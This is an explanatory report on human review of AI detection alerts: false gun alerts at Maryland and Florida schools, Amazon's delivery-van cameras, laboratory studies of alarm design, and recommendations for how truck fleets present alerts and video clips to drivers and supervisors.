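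The principal may well have thought the image showed a gun, but it was more useful to know that trained staff had already decided it did not. Examining the picture more closely made their decision easier to miss. This is a different problem from a picture making a false alert more convincing.

According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the students also allege that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the alert. If so, the officer received the evidence without its current status, because a screenshot doesn't change when an alert is cancelled. By 7:17, it would have been 11 minutes out of date.

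The main failure was therefore in passing on the correction, although the image had first misled Omnilert's staff or at least left them unsure enough to forward it. The district's protocol did not require a police response. Only the district's safety department validates or cancels alerts, and principals receive them "for awareness purposes". But the district's spokeswoman first said the principal had followed protocol by telling the school's police officer, then clarified that principals should work directly with the central safety staff.

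Fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. Sending an alert to more people makes it more likely that someone spots a mistake, but also that someone misses the correction. If each of 15 recipients had an independent 2% chance of overlooking a cancellation, the chance that at least one did would be 26%. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its safety director said the district had had no false positives, but he also described contacting parents about toy weapons, so he apparently doesn't count toys as errors.

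Omnilert expressed regret but told CNN that "the process functioned as intended", according to Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. That claim is less convincing for the whole process, because the inspector general found that the design of the notifications could contribute to such mistakes, but it reasonably describes the first few minutes, when software flagged an object and people decided what it was. Police said their officers responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had. The school district said the inspector general's report confirmed its own review, agreed to adopt the recommendations and retrained its administrators.

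The students' lawsuit alleges that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). The district did have a protocol, so the dispute will probably be about whether it was adequate and whether staff knew it. The inspector general could not verify the district's claim that it had trained principals in person, because the district had no attendance logs. The students want a court to bar the district from using the system until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group that represents them.

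Allen's family also asked whether race played a part, since all four boys are Black. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which analyses objects and movement, not race. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called for help if the boys had been white. The finding about the software does not settle that question, because a person looking at the image sees the student as well as the object.

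### How many alerts the reviewers rejected

The inspector general's figures show that the system depended heavily on review. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that its software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts Omnilert forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, Omnilert would forward 400 alerts for every 10,000 flagged objects, and fewer than four would require notifying the police.

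The lawsuit cites the investigation to claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this is an overstatement, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Classifying an alert about a realistic toy depends on whether the test is that the object looks like a gun or that someone is in danger.

According to the lawsuit, the software gave Allen's image a 90% probability of showing a firearm. Anyone who took that to mean a 90% chance that police were needed would have been badly overconfident, because few forwarded alerts required them. People still paid attention to the system despite its unreliability, whereas many students in the chemical-plant experiment stopped paying attention to alarms they could not check. A principal who suspects a gun has far more to lose than those students had.

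Reviewers who reject many alerts are not necessarily accurate. The 96% figure does not show whether any of the rejected objects were real guns, and a reviewer who rejected every alert would have an even higher figure.

### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, a different system, ZeroEyes, flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. He was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day, and he was carrying a clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle" (police report quoted in WKMG News 6, *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, 2025).

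ZeroEyes says trained employees review every alert before they send it. This alert reached the police, the school went into lockdown, and an officer searched classrooms without finding a gunman. Dispatchers then told the officer that the suspected weapon was probably a musical instrument. The officer found the student in the band room, where children were hiding, questioned him, and took no further action.

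Unlike in Baltimore County, the correction reached the officer during the search, before he found the student. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) attributes the correction to a closer look at the image police had received, while WKMG News 6 refers to a further review of the school's cameras. If the Post is right, the first reviewer missed or discounted evidence against the alert that was in the image. If the dispatchers watched other footage, they may have had information that the reviewer lacked.

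The costume may have made the mistake harder for a person to catch. Context often helps a reviewer catch a detector's errors, but here the visible context supported the wrong conclusion. The image did not show that it was a dress-up day, which would have explained the costume, though someone at the school could have told the reviewer.

ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo denied that there had been an error and gave the Post two reasons. He said the image strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad", which suggests that it misled the reviewer. He also said schools want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt", so the reviewer might instead have suspected a clarinet and sent the alert anyway.

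The second defence is that a reviewer can have good reason to forward an image that probably doesn't show a gun. If ignoring a gunman were 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary police response, the decision model would have a reviewer forward any image with more than about a 0.1% chance of showing a real gun. Forwarding a false alert would then be weak evidence that the image had persuaded anyone. However, the calculation also depends on what happens after the alert is forwarded, because an unnecessary response can itself put children in danger, as the Baltimore County students' experience shows.

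Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union gave the Post another explanation, arguing that a person alerted by a computer to a gun, and told that seconds may be critical, will err on the side of calling it a weapon. The reviewer would then be deferring to the alert rather than weighing the consequences of a mistake. This is plausible, but nobody has published what this reviewer thought, and the police would have received the same message under all three explanations.

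A rule may also have forced the lockdown. The principal wrote to parents that the way the student held the instrument "triggered the Code Red to activate", which suggests that the school locked down when it received the alert, without a separate decision about the image. The superintendent said the system had worked as intended. Kylee Ciullo, a parent, agreed and complained that the letter had left out the costume, so other families were joking that the system couldn't recognise a clarinet. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned that false reports could cause alarm fatigue and be dangerous when armed police arrive expecting a gunman.

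### Amazon drivers who could not see the evidence

In early 2021, Amazon began installing Netradyne cameras in the vans of the contractors that deliver its parcels. Vice's *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021) reported on the resulting disputes, drawing on interviews with six drivers and the owner of one delivery company. A Los Angeles driver said his camera issued a warning to keep a safe distance whenever another car cut in front of him. The event then went to Amazon and counted towards a weekly evaluation that affected his bonus.

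Drivers complained about penalties for events the camera may have detected correctly, as well as about faulty detection. In the Los Angeles example, the van probably was too close to the car ahead, and the error was in blaming the driver. Others objected to being penalized for checking their side mirrors, which is good driving even though the camera may have been right that they looked away from the road. An Oklahoma driver said in HotHardware's *Why Are Amazon's AI Camera Overlords Punishing Good Delivery Drivers?* that the camera misread yield signs as stop signs and sometimes flagged a stop sign on a dirt road that had none.

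A short clip of the road could settle most of these cases by showing that another car cut in or that there was no stop sign. The drivers had the most reason to check this evidence and knew the most about what had happened. But according to Vice, the footage went to Amazon and the delivery companies, and drivers who asked to see the images behind their penalties got no answer.

Amazon said that the cameras provide a record and that contractors can appeal an event to have it removed from their scorecard, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon's AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul*. The article added that appeals take time and effort. ExtremeTech's *AI Is Penalizing Amazon Delivery Drivers for Errors They Aren't Making* (2021) reported that contractors with hundreds of events a week rarely contested them because Amazon almost never changed its decision.

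A low success rate for appeals could mean that most events were valid, that the clips misled Amazon's reviewers, or that nobody watched the clips carefully. The drivers' accounts best fit a rule that counted each event unless someone overturned it. Under such a rule, a clip can protect a driver only if someone opens it, and a contractor has to decide whether one driver's score is worth the work of appealing.

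Amazon also said that accidents and safety violations had fallen since it installed the cameras, as Jackson reported for Business Insider. That could be true even if the drivers were right, because a camera can make driving safer on average and still penalise some people unfairly. Drivers also described stopping twice, once at the sign for the camera and again where they could see the junction, which would reduce recorded violations without improving safety.

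These accounts are five years old, and both the software and the appeals process may have improved since. The drivers' position between two companies is still contentious. Bloomberg's *Amazon Trump Settlement Win Showed Just How Tough Delivery Drivers Have It* (2026) describes a long legal fight over whether Amazon, as well as its contractor, employed a group of drivers, which began after they joined a union in 2023. Their position also matters for a disputed clip when one company controls the score and another employs the driver, although the legal fight was not about cameras.

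### Estimating risk from a few failures

The Kenwood incident shows that a reviewer's correct decision does not always stop a false alarm. But these cases became news because they went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often reviewers make mistakes or their corrections are missed. Omnilert sent Baltimore County staff thousands of alerts in about two years, and most led to no police response. Alerts that were not publicised may also have been mishandled, since a principal could have overlooked many cancellations without calling anyone.

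The selection of incidents also leaves out cases in which an image helped. When a reviewer recognises an umbrella and closes the alert, there is no police report. A truck driver whose manager dismisses a false phone-use alert has no reason to call a journalist. The drivers who told Together for Safer Roads that footage had cleared them were disputing fault in a crash, not a false alert.

Images also cannot help reviewers when the software misses a weapon, because reviewers see only what it flags. Antioch High School in Nashville was using Omnilert in January 2025 when a student shot and killed a classmate. The Post cites a CNN report that the gunman was too far from the cameras for the system to detect his weapon. An injured student sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that it had not adequately disclosed such limits, and no court has ruled on the claim.

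It is also unclear what would have happened at Kenwood without a picture. The principal, with no image to enlarge, might have noticed the cancellation. But the safety officials could not have rejected the alert by looking at it, and might have sent the police themselves at 7:05. Omnilert's staff also could not have screened alerts by eye, so the district would have faced many more of them with no quick way to tell which were false.

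## How to design alerts and the evidence shown with them

A fleet that installs cameras must decide when an alert should sound, how it should reach the driver, and what a supervisor should see before acting on it. Experiments answer some questions about the alert itself fairly directly. Advice about event clips relies more on studies of other kinds of images, and some of it is based only on reasoning.

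### Where to set the threshold

HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, advises that every alarm should be useful to the operator, have a defined response, and leave enough time for that response. The advice is for process plants such as the Milford Haven refinery, where staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before an explosion in 1994. It also suits trucks, so a fleet that can't say what a driver should do when an alert sounds should leave that alert off.

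For the remaining alerts, a fleet should normally use one threshold for warning the driver and a stricter one for sending the event to a supervisor, because a false alarm harms the driver more when it reaches a supervisor. The fleet should judge a lower threshold by the predictive value of the extra alerts it lets through, which is worse than the average for all alerts. With the invented detector from the first section, only 1% of the extra alerts are true, so they are worth having only if a miss does at least 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible for a collision warning, but hardly for a phone event that could put a formal warning on a driver's record.

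The calculation leaves out how people react to the extra false alarms, and experiments on this have had conflicting results. Wickens and Colcombe concluded in 2007 that misses were serious enough to justify more false alarms. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found that false alarms affected reliance as well as compliance, so people whose system gave many false alarms also took more precautions while it was silent. A low threshold may therefore use up some of the attention the system was supposed to free.

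The number of alerts matters as well as their accuracy. For control rooms in steady operation, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) rates one alarm every five minutes as manageable and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. Ten drivers who each reached Samsara's cap of 48 inattention events a day would send a supervisor one clip a minute for an eight-hour shift. The supervisor could review clips later, unlike plant alarms, but would have no time left for coaching. The directorate's rates are too high for drivers, who would get 120 alerts in a ten-hour shift at one every five minutes.

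### Grading alerts by likelihood

A likelihood alarm has more than one level, so the operator knows how far to trust each alert. The idea dates from 1988. In a 2014 experiment, Wiczorek and Manzey gave 60 people the simulated chemical-plant job from their other studies. Half had an ordinary alarm, which showed a red light for every suspect container. The others had a two-level alarm, which showed red when a fault was likely and amber when it was only possible. Both systems flagged 68% of containers. Half of each group could also open a coloured picture of the container, and this picture had 16 green marks if the container was faulty and 15 if it was sound.

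| | Ordinary red alert | Amber warning | Red alarm in the two-level system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per 100 containers | 68 | 52 | 16 |
| Predictive value | 43% | 29% | 88% |
| Acted on, no picture available | 67% | 31% | 99% |
| Checked, picture available | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Acted on unchecked, picture available | 1% | 1% | 63% |

Without the picture, people made fewer wrong decisions with the two-level system because needless repairs fell from about 26 to 13 per 100 containers. The system probably didn't help them catch more faults. They could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, so their response rates imply that they ignored about ten true alerts per 100 containers with either system.

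With the picture, both groups made far fewer mistakes, and the two-level system was no longer more accurate than the ordinary alarm. People using the two-level system still completed more of their other task. According to the article's summary, checking slowed the other task only for people with the ordinary alarm, but the statistical test showed no clear difference in this slowdown between the systems.

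This is also one of the few experiments to compare the same alerts with and without a picture. People who could open the picture trusted the alarm more, although it was no more accurate. Their decisions improved too, so the extra trust did no visible harm. But the picture always showed whether the alarm was right. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings may not have measured trust at all, because no uncertainty was left. An event clip that sometimes misleads could raise trust too, but improve decisions much less.

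Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested a third alert level with 44 students, who saw no picture. With yellow, amber and red alerts, students acted on all 16 red ones, 12 of the 18 amber ones and one of the 34 yellow ones. Students with three levels made fewer wrong decisions than those with two, who did better than those with an ordinary alarm. Again, the improvement came from fewer needless repairs, not fewer missed faults. About six of the yellow alerts were true, and students ignored nearly all of them. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that the students may have treated yellow as green, in which case an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well.

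Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from using three alert levels instead of two. Wiczorek and Manzey object that those levels showed how close two aircraft were, which is more a measure of urgency than of likelihood.

The case for grading drivers' alerts is weak where a miss could kill someone, because people learn to ignore the lower grade. The case is stronger for nuisances such as a seat-belt reminder on a depot road. Supervisors have more to gain, since they can use grades to decide which clips to open first. But they shouldn't skip a clip because its grade is high. People in the 2014 experiment acted on most red alarms without checking, and about one red alarm in eight was false. Grades also have to be based on measured predictive value, not on the software's own confidence, which was allegedly 90% for the false alert at Kenwood High School.

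### Reaching a driver who is looking away

An in-cab alert should include sound or vibration, because a driver looking at a phone may not see a light. *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) describes three test-track experiments for the US government that provide the strongest evidence. In the first, 25 people typed emails or looked things up on a tablet while riding in a car that steered and controlled its own speed. The car occasionally alerted them to take over.

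Operators regained control in an average of 1.3 seconds when the seat vibrated and a light came on, compared with 4.8 seconds for the light alone. Without vibration, they took 2.9 seconds to respond to a red light and 6.3 seconds to respond to a yellow one, which some missed completely. The colour made no difference when the seat also vibrated.

In the second experiment, 56 people each drove for three hours. When the car drifted out of its lane without warning, drivers took over only after the experimenter spoke to them in 23 of 49 cases. When a light and vibration accompanied the drift, drivers needed the experimenter in one of 54 cases. Some drivers got reminders to watch the road, which began with a light and added vibration after five seconds. Some of them ignored the light and reacted only to the vibration. The average response time to the reminders rose from 2.4 seconds in the first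 hour to 3.0 seconds in the third.

Wording can matter as much as the signal. In the third experiment, participants took an average of 17 seconds to respond to a message to prepare to take over, shown with a countdown. They took an average of 2.3 seconds when an order to switch off the automation immediately was combined with braking. Those who waited were probably following the message. A fleet should therefore use an instruction such as "eyes on the road" for urgent alerts and keep softer wording for advice that can wait.

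These experiments do not show how drivers respond after weeks of false alarms, because the cars gave few alerts that people had reason to ignore. They also tested only lights and short messages as visual signals, not pictures. They do show that giving a distracted driver anything more to look at is a poor way to get a quick response. Weibull and colleagues likewise found that spoken alerts for emergency vehicles worked better than text.

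The main argument against sound and vibration is that they annoy people. Blanco and colleagues warn that people may reject vehicles that constantly beep or shake. One remedy is to mute alerts about things the operator has already noticed. Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues tested this in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) with 24 engineering students monitoring simulated plant readings. The system replaced the chime and yellow highlight with a silent outline if a student had looked at a reading at least twice just before its alarm and the reading also met a test for whether the alarm was predictable. Students preferred this to ordinary alarms, but it did not significantly improve their performance on another task.

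A system with a driver-facing camera could likewise mute a collision alert when the driver is watching the road. But people can look straight at a hazard without noticing it, so muting is safer for minor reminders than for collision alerts.

### What European law requires

The EU's distraction-warning rules take a similar approach to the test-track findings. Besides the time limits described earlier, the European Commission requires a visual warning together with sound, vibration or both. The warning may grow stronger until the driver looks back at the road. The rules applied to new vehicle types from 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles two years later, according to TRL's *Technical support to assess upgrades necessary to advanced driver distraction warning systems* (2023).

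Manufacturers must design the system to minimise false positives in real driving, but the clause gives no maximum rate. Drivers must be able to switch off either the warning or the whole system, and whichever they switch off comes back on the next time they start the vehicle. This is a compromise between safety and annoyance. n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) reports that testers found the beeping irritating, but data-protection experts were satisfied with the rules.

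In the authorities' spot checks, the test driver has no glasses, hat, mask or beard unless the manufacturer allows them, so a pass is weak evidence that the system works for a bearded driver in sunglasses. But the manufacturer must tell drivers about conditions that stop the camera from seeing enough of their face, and this could help them judge how much to trust the system.

Other countries may soon have similar rules. In March 2026, the parties to the UN's vehicle agreement voted 35 to 0 to adopt Regulation No. 183, which draws on the EU rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). The EU requirements cover warnings to drivers, so a fleet that adds its own camera still has to decide what its supervisors should see and how they should use it.

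### When to show the clip

In-cab screens should not show clips until the truck is parked, because drivers have no time to inspect a picture while driving and should not have to. Once the truck is parked, a clip could show the driver why an alert sounded or let the driver contest it.

Supervisors should watch an unedited clip before they penalize a driver or put anything on the driver's record, but a dark or unclear clip isn't enough to justify a penalty. Checking worked well in the chemical-plant experiments, where the picture was always clear, but the radiologists in Sossavi and colleagues' study upheld about half of the false marks they reviewed.

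Less serious events don't always need a review. If the only consequence is a general safety reminder, opening every clip may not be worth the effort. When a control-room reviewer gets an urgent alert, such as one about a drowsy driver, the clip should come with it. The reviewer should call the driver even if the clip leaves some doubt, because an unnecessary call does little harm.

### Judging the clip before seeing the label

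People can accept wrong advice about an image they are able to judge for themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

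One remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways to make people think harder. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

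Together, the three methods made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than showing the suggestion immediately, but didn't eliminate the problem. Because the result combines all three methods, it doesn't show how much deciding first contributed. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. A supervisor with hundreds of clips to review might well enter a careless first answer to reach the next screen. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off between better decisions and frustration in research on such methods.

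*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) compared 80 trainee teachers who made their own decision about each of 12 classroom scenarios before seeing an AI recommendation with 80 who saw the recommendation first. Half the recommendations were misleading, and the trainees who decided first were less likely to be misled. They also had an extra stage in which to review their answer, so the order may not explain the whole difference.

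In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, and making a provisional decision before seeing its advice did not add to the time they spent. Those who decided first found the advice less useful. They may have depended on it less, which is the aim, but people who have committed to an answer may also resist correct advice. A fleet that tries this method should count how often supervisors reject true alerts as well as how often they accept false ones.

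Hiding the label from supervisors isn't enough, because they know the software flagged every clip in the inbox, and they can guess why if nearly all of the clips concern phones. The fleet could mix in some clips from randomly chosen moments and ask what the driver is doing in each. Adding 20 such clips for every 100 alerts would increase the work by about a fifth. The fleet would learn how often supervisors see a phone where there is none, and might find dangers that the software missed. The extra work is easiest to justify for events that could lead to discipline.

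Annotations should also stay hidden until the supervisor has answered, because boxes on X-rays made physicians agree with advice faster, even when it was wrong. The supervisor should then be able to switch the box on and change the answer. The software should keep both answers, because comparing them across the fleet would show whether seeing the box tends to correct mistakes or introduce them.

### Showing more than the flagged seconds

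For following distance and hard braking, the clip should include the seconds before the event. A clip that begins when the alert sounds can show that a truck was too close to the car ahead, but not that the car had just cut in. Amazon's drivers complained about being penalized when other cars cut in front of them.

A supervisor who reviews 96 clips in a day would need eight minutes to play them all at five seconds each, and 32 minutes at 20 seconds. Longer clips also expose more of what a driver does in the cab. A sensible default is a short clip with earlier footage available on request, except for events such as tailgating that depend on what came before.

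A second camera angle that the detector did not use can help settle whether an object was a phone, because an object that looks like a phone from the windscreen may look different from the side. But a second camera costs more, and many drivers already dislike having one pointed at them. The argument for adding it comes from the decision model, not from a trial, so a fleet would do well to test it on a few trucks and see how often it changes supervisors' decisions before paying for more.

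### Returning corrections to the people who saw the alert

When a reviewer cancels an alert, the cancellation should appear on the alert itself, wherever someone can open it. The principal at Kenwood missed a cancellation that came in a separate text message. An alert that opens in a live page can show its current status above the picture. Because a screenshot doesn't update, people who act on alerts should have to check the live page before they call the police or discipline a driver.

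Drivers should also learn which of their alerts reviewers rejected. Otherwise they hear the false alarm but never find out that a reviewer also judged it false. Some drivers might comply less if they discover that most alerts are false, but their trust would then be closer to the system's real accuracy, and the fleet would have a good reason to fix the detector.

Supervisors need feedback too, although in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment feedback helped only with the better of the two aids. Fleet managers rarely know the right answer for every clip, but they can have two experienced reviewers check a random sample, including events that supervisors dismissed, and give supervisors the results.

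An appeal should go to someone who does not know the first supervisor's decision, and the driver should be able to see the clip and add an explanation. A successful appeal should correct the driver's score, with no time limit such as Motive's four weeks. It would also be fairer to count an event only after a person has watched it, because Amazon's contractors rarely found an appeal worth the effort. That would take more of the reviewers' time, and a fleet that can't spare it should stop using unreviewed events for pay or discipline.

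Alert records can show whether these procedures work. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate advises plants to keep a log that includes suppressed alarms and use it to find the few alarms that cause most of the load. It also treats very short response times as a sign that operators aren't using the system as intended. A fleet could look for supervisors who uphold a five-second event after reviewing it for only two seconds.

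### The design choices compared

Confidence here means confidence that the choice would help a fleet with truck cameras.

| Choice | Audience | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add sound or vibration to visual alerts | Driver | Test-track experiments with distracted drivers; EU law also requires it for distraction warnings | High |
| Show no pictures while the truck is moving | Driver | Short response times and US guidance on glances away from the road | High |
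| Use a stricter threshold for supervisors than for urgent in-cab alerts | Both | Cost calculations; experiments disagree about the effects of false alarms | Moderate |
| Grade in-cab alerts by likelihood | Driver | Laboratory studies found fewer needless actions but no fewer misses | Low |
| Use likelihood to decide which clips to open first | Supervisor | The same studies, in which people checked doubtful alerts more often | Moderate |
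| Watch an unedited clip before any penalty | Supervisor | Laboratory checks with clear pictures; medical reviewers still upheld many false marks | Moderate |
| Judge the clip before seeing the label | Supervisor | Experiments on meals and teaching found less acceptance of wrong advice | Moderate |
| Hide annotations until the first judgement | Supervisor | Indirect evidence from X-rays | Low |
| Include the seconds before a tailgating or braking event | Supervisor | Drivers' accounts and reasoning about what the clip can show | Moderate |
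| Add a second camera angle | Supervisor | Reasoning about independent evidence | Low |
| Show cancellations on the alert itself | Supervisor | One well-documented incident | Moderate |
| Report rejected alerts to drivers and allow appeals | Both | Drivers' accounts and one laboratory study of feedback | Moderate |
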